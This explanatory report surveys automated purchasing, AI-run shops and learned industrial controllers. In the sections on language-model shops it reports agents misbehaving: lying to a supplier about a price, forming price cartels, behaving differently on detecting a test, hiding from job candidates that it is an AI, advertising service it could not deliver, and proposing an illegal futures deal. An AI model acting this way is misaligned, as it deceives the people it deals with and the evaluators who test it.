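People at Amazon still decide which ordering policy to use. As *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) explains, the company tests new supply-chain policies in live experiments, then launches them or rolls them back. A change in buying takes weeks to show up in revenue. People can also disagree about the results, since a policy that raises revenue may tie up more money in stock.

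By October 2025, a single learned policy was managing replenishment for everything Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses. The policy keeps the form of the old rule. Its network produces five coefficients, one each for recent sales, longer-term sales, the near forecast, the distant forecast and a constant. The software multiplies each input by its coefficient, adds the results to get a target, and subtracts existing stock. For example, using only two of the inputs, recent sales of 100 with a coefficient of 1.5 and a forecast of 120 with a coefficient of 3 would give a target of 510. A warehouse with 380 units in stock or on order would then order 130.

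This form makes sensible orders easier to learn but does not rule out absurd ones. Xie and colleagues point out that the network could in principle learn to undo the rule, because its coefficients can also depend on existing stock. Columbia Business School is therefore putting it a little too strongly when it describes the form as a constraint on the AI's decisions.

The gains look real but modest. When Alibaba extended the policy to most of its products in April 2025, stock turned over one day faster for imported goods and two days faster for domestic ones than in a simulation of the old system, with no clear change in shortages. The company estimates that this reduced its 5 billion yuan of stock by 350 million, which saves about 13.3 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. An earlier pilot cut the average time in stock by 9.5 days, but Alibaba chose products with serious inventory problems,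 and some of those might have improved anyway.

JD.com, a Chinese rival, is at an earlier stage. In *ORPR*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained a network to imitate a conventional optimiser's decisions, then refined it by trial and error. In a one-month trial with 331 snack products, holding costs fell by about 30 percent compared with JD.com's existing algorithm, and products were in stock more often. The trial provides little evidence about how the method would perform on seasonal products such as winter coats.

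Walmart says that "agentic systems" help it anticipate demand and decide where to keep inventory, and that some of its assistants are on a path to greater autonomy, but it gives no figures on ordering. The policies at Amazon, Alibaba and JD.com are specialised networks that output quantities, unlike the language models that researchers have put in charge of small shops.

### When buyers overrule the software

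Alibaba's buyers could once ignore an algorithm's recommendations. *AI vs. human buyers*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues, describes how the company then began trying a system that made those recommendations final. Whether that is wise depends on what information buyers have that the software lacks. Retailers of car parts have tested this directly.

For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a US chain whose software flagged slow-selling parts for removal from particular stores but did not place orders. Buyers rejected more than half of its recommendations. For twelve months, the chain followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

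Buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but raised it by more than 23 percent for parts new to the market. New parts have little sales history for software to learn from, and while cars are under warranty, dealers do most of the repairs and get parts directly from the manufacturers. Those manufacturers know which parts are selling, and buyers can ask them. Most of the chain's parts were older, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones.

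A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let merchants at a spare-parts chain change the forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but not the algorithm's decision. Profit was 4.92 percent higher than with automation alone. According to their web appendix, merchants made changes to about 80 percent of established products.

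An adjustment adds some error of its own, so it improves the forecast only if it offsets enough of the software's error. In the appendix's notation, ε is the software's error and η the merchant's change, and the variance of the combined error is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\eta^2 + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

The changes alone added 2,361 to the variance, but their tendency to offset the software's errors reduced it by 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770. The 20 percent of products with the highest margins accounted for 97 percent of the net gain, and adjustments to some low-margin products lost money.

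Together, the experiments suggest that people do better when they supply missing information than when they veto the result. PJM's dispatchers similarly supply information when they correct a demand forecast and let the optimiser choose the plants. But the experiments also differed in other ways. A buyer asked to drop a product may defend it out of attachment, which is unrelated to the stage at which the buyer intervenes.

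Managers sometimes override the system even when they have no information that it lacks. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field study of shop managers, found that they kept postponing orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing. But a researcher on the Alibaba study told Chicago Booth that buyers were still needed to talk to suppliers and to coordinate with marketing on products with frequent promotions.

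### The bullwhip effect

Even when the software at every company in a supply chain follows a sensible rule, the results for the whole chain can be bad. Small changes in what customers buy can grow into large swings in what factories make, which researchers call the bullwhip effect.

Take a shop, a wholesaler and a factory that each order up to a target, with a lead time of four weeks. Each forecasts demand as the average of the past four weeks, so its target is the total of those weeks plus a fixed margin. Every week it replaces what it sold and adds any rise in the target:

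$$q_t = d_t + (d_t - d_{t-4}) = 2d_t - d_{t-4}$$

where d is the demand it sees and q is its order, or the factory's production. Customers have been buying 100 units a week. In week 1 they begin to buy 110, and they never change again.

| Units per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–8 | Weeks 9–12 | From week 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 120 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
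| Wholesaler orders | 140 | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Factory makes | 180 | 60 | 120 | 110 |

The shop orders 120 units because it needs 10 more to meet sales and another 10 to build up its stock. The wholesaler cannot tell the two apart, so it treats the whole increase as demand, and the factory repeats the error on a larger scale. A 10 percent rise in sales has led the factory to increase production by 80 percent and then cut it to little more than half the original level.

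No program in this chain has malfunctioned, and a person checking the wholesaler's order of 140 would find that it followed correctly from the shop's orders. The remedy is to base all three companies' forecasts on what customers buy, which the wholesaler's own books don't show. The factory then makes 140 units a week for four weeks and 110 a week after that, with no slump. Keeping the targets fixed would remove the amplification, but the safety margin would no longer suit the higher demand.

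Learned policies do not automatically solve this problem. Madeka and colleagues trained theirs on the assumption that the retailer's orders do not affect delivery times, which is reasonable for a small customer but doubtful for one that can empty a supplier's warehouse. In an earlier system, Alibaba researchers tried to account for the supplier's reaction by estimating, according to Chicago Booth, how a large order would change the delivery time and the share of the order that arrived. The published results of the Amazon and Alibaba trials cover only the retailers' own stock and sales, so they do not show whether the systems made things easier or harder for suppliers.

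### The five questions applied to purchasing

Companies set the goal in all these systems by choosing a service level, a measure of profit or how much weight to give empty shelves. The software cannot decide that working conditions at a supplier matter more than turnover. It is automated under the ISO/IEC definition, although an order sent without a buyer's involvement is autonomous under Arthur's.

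The formula fixes every order once the inputs are known. Nobody wrote Alibaba's learned policy line by line, and the company aims to retrain it about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, but it may still fail the test in *Discovering Agents*. Suppose suppliers began to deliver only half of each order. Stocks would fall and the policy would order more, much as a thermostat keeps the heating on longer in a cold house. But its training simulation assumes that orders arrive in full. Retraining would repeat that assumption, so the policy would probably not learn to double its orders until an engineer changed the simulation. Alibaba's earlier system, which estimated how much suppliers would deliver, might have done better on this test.

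The policy handles products ranging from bestsellers to goods that hardly ever sell, but it only chooses a number for each product and warehouse. People still do most of the work of finding new products and planning promotions, though Amazon's software also sets prices and accepts or refuses some suppliers' offers.

People have days to correct an individual order, far longer than a grid dispatcher has to act, but they can check very few orders. Alibaba's policy typically reviews each product in each warehouse every four or seven days, which adds up to more than one decision a second around the clock. Staff can monitor totals and exceptions, which would reveal a large excess of socks in one warehouse but perhaps not a small error spread across thousands of products. They also need permission to act on what they notice, and Amazon made that permission harder to get.

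Without staff, the software could keep sending orders for as long as suppliers accepted them. Its forecasts would gradually go out of date, and nobody would tidy up the colour categories. The bigger limit is that someone still has to make the goods, deliver them and, in most warehouses, put them on a shelf.

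## Language models given a shop to run

Software that orders stock leaves most of the other work of running a shop to people. Since 2025, researchers have been giving the whole job to language-model agents, in simulations and in a few real shops. The first real shop consisted of little more than a refrigerator.

### Project Vend in 2025

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, let Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

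Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. It answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, on the messaging service Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long to process at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the model.

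The shop lost money. Claudius turned down a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It lost the most on tungsten cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid. Customers also talked it into discounts. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25 percent staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

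On the night of 31 March, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at the address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. On the morning of 1 April, it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. Anthropic could not explain what caused this or how the agent recovered.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase. Anthropic switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, gave it software for tracking customers, and showed it the purchase price of every item. Claudius could now take payment before ordering, but it still had to ask a person before buying anything. Anthropic also added two agents. Clothius designed and sold custom clothing and gifts, and Seymour Cash was Claudius's chief executive and set its sales targets.

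The business expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. Prompts now made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting, so its prices rose and its promises became more realistic. Clothius helped too, but the chief executive, Seymour Cash, probably did not. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after Seymour Cash arrived, but refunds tripled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

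These results don't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic altered the model, tools and prompts over the same months, and its employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. The shop was also still easy to cheat. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, and the shop went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

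### A goal in words and a contract for onions

An ordering formula's goal is expressed in numbers, such as the cost of a missed sale and the cost of a leftover unit, whereas Claudius was given its goal in a sentence. Nobody had specified how much profit it should give up to please a customer, so the model decided each time someone asked for a discount, usually in the customer's favour. Anthropic suspects that the model did this because it had been trained to be helpful. If so, part of the goal it pursued in running the shop came from training unrelated to shopkeeping.

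Claudius also had no fixed steps to follow, and it could try almost anything it could start with a web search or a message. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it began trading in what it called specialty metal items. When another employee suggested taking advance orders, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service. A reorder formula could not have done either, because it only sets quantities for products already on its list.

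The agents' response to an unusual request in the second phase shows both the benefit and the danger of this freedom. An engineer asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash named two possible wholesalers, took a middle estimate of 65 cents a pound, and proposed terms for 400 pounds, which would come to $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the price had risen by then, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen, the engineer would pay the shop. At 80 cents a pound, the shop would owe $60.

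The contract was workable but illegal under the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such deals in the United States. Neither agent mentioned the law, but another employee did, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan. The designers had not foreseen a trade in onion futures, so they had written no rule that would have produced or blocked the offer.

### Newer models in simulated shops

The models in Project Vend are now well out of date. Newer ones have mostly run simulated shops, which are cheaper and easier to compare. Andon Labs built the first of these tests, *Vending-Bench* (2025), before the office shop opened. In it, agents running a simulated vending machine often got worse over time, although each step was simple.

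The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives a model $500 and one simulated year. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones may go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The instructions say that only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these averages from September:

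| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best models no longer deteriorate during the year, but they still have room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times the top score. Andon Labs did not get this figure by having a person take the test.

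A newer model does not always score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It identified the test and reproduced details from the published paper. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. Its score may therefore partly reflect how it behaves when it detects signs of a test.

Some models also lied or colluded to make money, though nobody had asked them to. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the rival matched that price. When several models ran competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, whereas Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break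 deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model runs a shop better than conventional software would, which the scores above don't show. It simulated 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, with demand based largely on a vending company's sales records. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. The study compared the agents with a program that restocked up to a target level, much like the formula in the shop example, and adjusted prices and products by fixed rules.

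| Manager | Final net assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Rule-based program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, in all three of its attempts. Its computing cost roughly $240 per run, which is small compared with its lead of 98,000 yuan. The other models made errors that a formula would avoid. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted little stock, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days. The test shows that a language model can beat a decent formula, but it doesn't show how often to expect this, because it covers one simulated market and leaves out some of the strongest current models.

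### Real shops in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, an AI agent based on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the goods, hired painters by phone and interviewed job candidates, sometimes without telling them it was an AI. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend.

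The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it, according to a summary in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. Luna calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, and rent alone accounts for half of that. In September, Slashdot relayed a visiting reporter's account that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. These losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability, because nobody ran a similar shop under a human manager for comparison. The founders say they want to study the agent rather than profit from retail. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose beyond marketing for Andon Labs.

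In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna needed a reminder of the relevant policy, which it had written itself. Andon Labs is the legal employer, and its own staff handle personnel matters.

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a lease, a budget and full operating authority, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The reported boom covers only the café's first two weeks, which is too short a time to judge the business.

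In the newest trial, the models also invented the businesses. On 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each began to run five online companies, with $1,000 for each. They had bank accounts, web hosting and advertising accounts, and they had to deliver every order within a day. The companies included a Santa service and a printer of funeral programmes. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours.

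GSMinfo's *ШІ-моделі від OpenAI, Anthropic і Google запустили 15 бізнесів* gives total sales of $826. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little on advertising. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 per company, while Gemini made one sale and lost $256. Gemini also advertised guaranteed 24-hour delivery of videos from Santa before it had hired an actor. Few new companies make a profit in three days, and Andon Labs itself warns that five companies per model are too few to rank the models.

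### Wide discretion over small sums

The agents that run these shops have far more discretion than the software that runs power grids or large warehouses, but they control far less.

| System | What it decides | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend's agents | Products, suppliers, prices, discounts, new services, replies to customers | Four vending machines; a target of $15,000 in sales for one quarter |
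| Alibaba's ordering policy | One quantity for each product and warehouse | More than 100,000 products; about 5 billion yuan of stock |
| The Texas dispatch software | Output levels, reserves and the resulting prices | About 1,250 generating units |

The last column mixes different measures, but the gap is too large for that to matter. One practical reason for the gap is testing. Amazon could test its ordering policy on old sales data because the policy outputs only quantities. Old data can't show how a shop agent would respond to a customer who asks for an onion contract, so the practical way to find out is to let it trade, preferably with small sums. The gap reflects what companies are willing to risk more than any technical limit on the sums an agent can handle, so it could narrow if agents prove reliable.

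### How independent are the agents?

People set the goal in all these trials. Seymour Cash gave Claudius its sales targets, but only to pursue the profit that people had asked for. Anthropic had told Claudius that it could sell unusual items, so metal cubes were not the kind of new domain that ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy requires. By that definition, the agent was still automated. But it had more influence over its goal than a dispatch program does, because it had to work out what the wording of that goal required in each case.

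People fixed very little of these agents' behaviour beforehand, and the agents faced a wide range of situations. They come closer than any ordering formula to what Hager and colleagues call autonomy, reaching a given goal in conditions nobody wrote rules for, though they attempted this more often than they achieved it. A language-model agent might also pass the test in *Discovering Agents* without an engineer's help, because it can read that an action had the wrong effect and try something else. But the correction may not last. In Shi and colleagues' simulation, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. It corrected the mistake, then repeated the same four requests five days later.

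People could follow what Claudius was doing, because it wrote in plain English and had to ask before buying. Employees stopped the onion deal and kept Claudius from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic doesn't say how many times people intervened, so the interventions can't be compared with a grid operator's records. Claudius also had an unusual number of observers for a small shop, many of them AI specialists looking for mistakes. A supplier who receives a false price quote by email, however, can't see the agent's reasoning.

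The real shops would soon stop running without people to sign the lease, employ the staff and fill the shelves. In a simulation, software does the physical work. The online companies depended less on people, and the models fulfilled all 12 paid orders. But at the rate they were losing money, Claude's five companies would have used up their starting capital in about sixteen days.

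## Factories and process plants, with fixed programs and with learned controllers

The real shops run by language models still needed people to fill the shelves, but some factories leave most physical work to machines and have hardly anyone on the floor. Manufacturers call them lights-out or dark factories, because robots can work without lighting. Under the strict definition in *Lights Out Automation*, an article in the trade magazine Assembly, human hands never touch the product. According to the article, the technology for such plants often exists already, but there is no business case for them, especially in assembly.

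### Robots that build robots at FANUC

The best-known example is at the foot of Mount Fuji, where FANUC makes industrial robots and the electronic controls for machine tools. A Bloomberg Businessweek article quoted in BLDGBLOG's *The Robot A-Z* (2010) describes perhaps four people on a floor the size of a football field. *More Robots = More Jobs* (2014), by the trade journalist Anderson, reports 20 factories on the site with more than 2,700 robots. In the one he walked through, rows of machines ran untended, and the only worker in sight was carrying what looked like cleaning or lubricating equipment. Anderson was there for the company's open house, so FANUC chose what he saw.

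FANUC claims less automation for its factories than its reputation suggests. According to its *Introduction of Factories*, the machining factories can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. An automated warehouse sends pieces of metal to the machines that make motor parts, and robots load and unload them. But workers and collaborative robots together assemble the heavy parts of some products. In one factory, software tracks assembly and gives workers instructions for the next task.

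Industrial Automation India, a weaker source, goes further, reporting that several lines can run by themselves for weeks and that lighting is largely unnecessary. But FANUC says it monitors the light level in its machining factories, which suggests that someone there still needs light to see.

The machines can work unattended because their programs leave little to decide. A program for a machine tool lists where the cutter moves, how fast it turns and the order of the cuts. Robot arms have traditionally worked the same way. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), the arms could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense.

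If a part takes 20 minutes to cut, one machine can make 186 of them between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning. It needs 186 pieces of metal within a robot's reach, cutters that stay sharp for 62 hours, and a way to detect if they don't. FANUC's software monitors changes in accuracy, which reduces the number of defective parts. Running the machine unattended for that long therefore depends on how well people prepare it on Friday. Industrial Automation India lists the work that remains for people as system design, programming, preventive maintenance and supervision.

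### Xiaomi's phone factory

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, opened a phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024. It cost 2.4 billion yuan and has 11 phone production lines, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Starts Mass Producing Phones at New USD330 Million Smart Factory*. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* describes it as operating with no workers on site.

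Other reports contradict this. *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) relies heavily on company information but mentions people who load components into machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports that people also do supervision and maintenance, and that the whole line is 81 percent automated. New Atlas quotes Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, as claiming only that "100% of the key processes are automated". Both percentages can be right, since Xiaomi decides which processes are key.

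The production figures are just as unreliable. Xiaomi's marketing promised a phone every second, which would be 31.5 million a year. SlashGear gives the real rate as one every 3.15 seconds, but that is calculated from the plant's stated capacity of 10 million phones a year, not from a count of phones made. The six seconds in Duc's title can't be the time one phone spends in the factory, because each goes through seven stages and a long series of tests. It doesn't match the capacity either, since one phone every six seconds comes to about 5 million a year for the whole plant, or 58 million if each line produces at that rate.

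Software called the Hyper Intelligent Manufacturing Platform tracks component stock and finished batches, while robots carry phones between stages. Tsinghua University's *Immersion Day at Xiaomi* (2025) reports that visitors also saw a platform that coordinates the supply chain in real time. Planning still begins with the company, which chose the factory's first products, two folding phones. Quality control mostly means comparing products with specifications. Machines test each circuit board, then check the assembled phone's water resistance, appearance, battery use, camera and sound, and only phones that pass move on.

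Duc writes that the platform does not follow fixed instructions, and gives the example that its software recalculates the pump pressure when the weather makes glue thicker. This is useful, but a fixed rule could do it. For a simple liquid in a narrow nozzle, the flow is proportional to the pressure divided by the thickness, so a controller that measures glue 20 percent thicker than normal can raise the pressure by 20 percent to keep the flow the same. The platform may well use learned models elsewhere, but adjusting to the weather is not evidence of them, since an ordinary thermostat does that with a fixed rule.

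### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google, by contrast, kept its data centre staff and gave a learned model control of the cooling. Google (2016) announced in July that machine learning had reduced the energy it used for cooling by 40 percent. According to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, researchers trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. One group of networks predicted the building's efficiency, and two more groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could discard actions likely to break a limit.

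DeepMind measured efficiency as a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers used. It reported that the 40 percent saving in cooling energy cut the overhead, which is all energy not used by the computers, by 15 percent. If a building used 112 units of energy, 100 of them for its computers, the overhead would fall from 12 units to 10.2 and the total by 1.6 percent. The 40 percent figure came from a test at one live data centre, though DeepMind planned to extend the system.

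At this stage the software only recommended actions, and data-centre managers decided whether to carry them out, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The staff themselves wanted this to change. They told the developers that they had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the load over more equipment, but that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision.

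*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that took over data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from the data centre, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy the safety limits. It then sends the settings to the local control system, which checks them against its own limits before applying them.

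The software calculates a confidence level for each prediction and discards actions when confidence is low. If it still breaks a limit, the cooling switches automatically and gradually to a neutral state. Like Amazon's purchasing, the cooling moved from about level 4 to level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but staff can still end AI control at any time. The building's ordinary rules then take over.

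Savings grew from 12 percent at the launch to about 30 percent nine months later, which Gamble and Gao attribute to the growing amount of data. But they compared each site with its own earlier performance, so new equipment or a change in the computing load could account for part of the improvement. The 30 percent is lower than the advisory system's 40 percent, though the two figures may not be comparable. Google deliberately confined the software to a narrower range of settings when giving it direct control.

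### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

A learned controller had a harder job at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, because ordinary automation had already failed there. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Almost everything published about the controller comes from these companies and from Yokogawa, the automation firm that built it.

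A distillation column separates liquids by heating them, so that the one with the lower boiling point evaporates first. Butadiene is hard to separate because the substances mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant has to keep the liquid in the column at the right level to protect quality, and to use as much waste heat as possible because steam is expensive. Both depend on two valves, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

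Most valves in such plants are under PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative, a form of feedback that goes back about a century. The controller sets the valve to

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

where e is the gap between the target and the measurement. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to gaps that have built up over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. A more elaborate method, advanced process control, uses a mathematical model of the plant to choose targets for the PID controllers.

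Neither PID control nor advanced process control worked at Yokkaichi. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control handles simultaneous disturbances badly, and advanced process control copes poorly with liquids that vaporise quickly. Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly and upset the column. Experienced operators therefore set both valves by hand, around the clock.

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had developed a reinforcement-learning method called FKDPP. The companies introduced it in three steps:

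1. Engineers built a simulation of the plant from its design data, and the software learned to control the simulated column.
2. They checked the resulting controller against past records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions were acceptable. Operators typed its valve settings into the plant's control system themselves.
3. They let it set the valves directly, while the plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in force.

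The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that the products met their standards and that people had to do little more than monitor it. One staff member recalls getting several calls during those weeks from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators' nervousness later wore off.

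ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after nearly a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control remained stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the year, and that steam use was 40 percent lower than under manual control. According to a footnote, the saving applies only to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, not to the whole plant.

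The companies' 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's later case study says a new, more stable version began work after the shutdown, in April 2022. The old model might also have worked, but the controller's year of success is not evidence that one unchanged model kept working after the modifications.

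### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

A reinforcement-learning program begins without instructions for running the column. At each step it reads the sensors, which give it the state of the column. It chooses an action, here a setting for the valves, and receives a number called the reward. It then looks for the policy that brings the largest total reward,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

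where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

A drastically simplified column shows how the program learns. Suppose the liquid level is too high, and the program can boil some liquid off by opening either a steam valve or a waste-heat valve. The engineers subtract one point of reward for each percentage point between the level and its target, and one for each tonne of steam used. Steam brings the level to its target immediately and uses 1.5 tonnes, but the column keeps boiling too hard, and at the next step the level is 2 percentage points too low. Waste heat works more slowly: the level is still 2 percentage points too high after one step and reaches the target after two.

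The program knows none of this. It keeps an estimate of the total reward for each action in each state, and all the estimates start at zero. After every step, it replaces the old estimate with the reward it has just received plus γ times its best estimate for the state it has reached. With γ at 0.9, the first few attempts might go like this:

| Attempt | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
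| Opens the steam valve when the level is high | −1.5 + 0.9 × 0 | −1.5 |
| Next step: the column boils too hard, and the level drops | −2 + 0.9 × 0 | −2 |
| Opens the waste-heat valve when the level is high | −2 + 0.9 × 0 | −2 |
| Opens the steam valve again when the level is high | −1.5 + 0.9 × (−2) | −3.3 |

After three attempts, the program rates steam above waste heat, because its estimate for steam includes only the immediate result. The fourth attempt adds what the program has by then learned about the overshoot, which lowers the estimate for steam to −3.3. Waste heat stays at −2, so the program now prefers it. Nobody programmed in the fact that steam causes an overshoot or a rule to wait for the slower method.

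It did need to try both valves, including the worse one. In a real column, such attempts could spoil the product or cause an accident, so Yokogawa's software learned in a simulation. The real method also has to handle many sensors and valves that can be partly open, so it can't keep a separate estimate for every state and has to base its estimate for a new state on similar ones. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute, says that FKDPP can still find a robust policy in a limited number of trials.

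He also calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning, and the small example supports this. If the engineers subtract only a tenth of a point for each tonne of steam, the total for steam becomes −0.15 − 1.8 = −1.95, which is slightly better than −2. The same program in the same column then learns to use steam, so changing one number in the reward reverses a policy that the engineers did not write themselves.

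### Learning from a real building

Researchers at DeepMind and Google had no accurate simulation when they extended their work to other buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let their controller learn from the real equipment at a university and at a site that combined a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

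Both had chiller plants, which cool water and pump it around the buildings. Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was the negative of the energy used. Separate limits covered comfort and safety, with 59 on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

The controller searched through about 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the results of each over the next fifteen minutes, and the spread of their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty. The controller added this uncertainty to the predicted power use. If the networks predicted 500 kW for setting A, give or take 10, and 490 kW for setting B, give or take 30, it would compare 510 with 520 and choose A. It allowed for uncertainty in the same way when checking sensor limits, so water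 predicted at 44.2°F, give or take 1 degree, would fail a limit of 45°F.

In 5 percent of cases, it explored by subtracting the uncertainty instead. B then scores 460 against 490 for A and is the more likely choice. This wastes a little energy if B turns out badly, but the networks learn from the result when they are retrained that day.

Exploration mattered because the networks could learn very little from the buildings' old records. The existing controller followed fixed rules and had often used the same settings for months. Networks trained on these records could therefore predict energy use quite well from the weather and the demand for cooling alone, which made them useless for choosing settings. The researchers had to select the inputs by hand and train the networks only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much data from the rule-based one.

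They also wrote rules by hand to decide how many chillers ran, because a chiller was not supposed to switch on and off more than once in two hours and the networks could predict only fifteen minutes ahead.

To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the two controllers for three months and compared hours with similar weather and demand. This is a better test than Google's comparison with past performance. The learned controller used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, and it stayed within the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based one did. It saved less in hot weather, when the equipment was running near its maximum.

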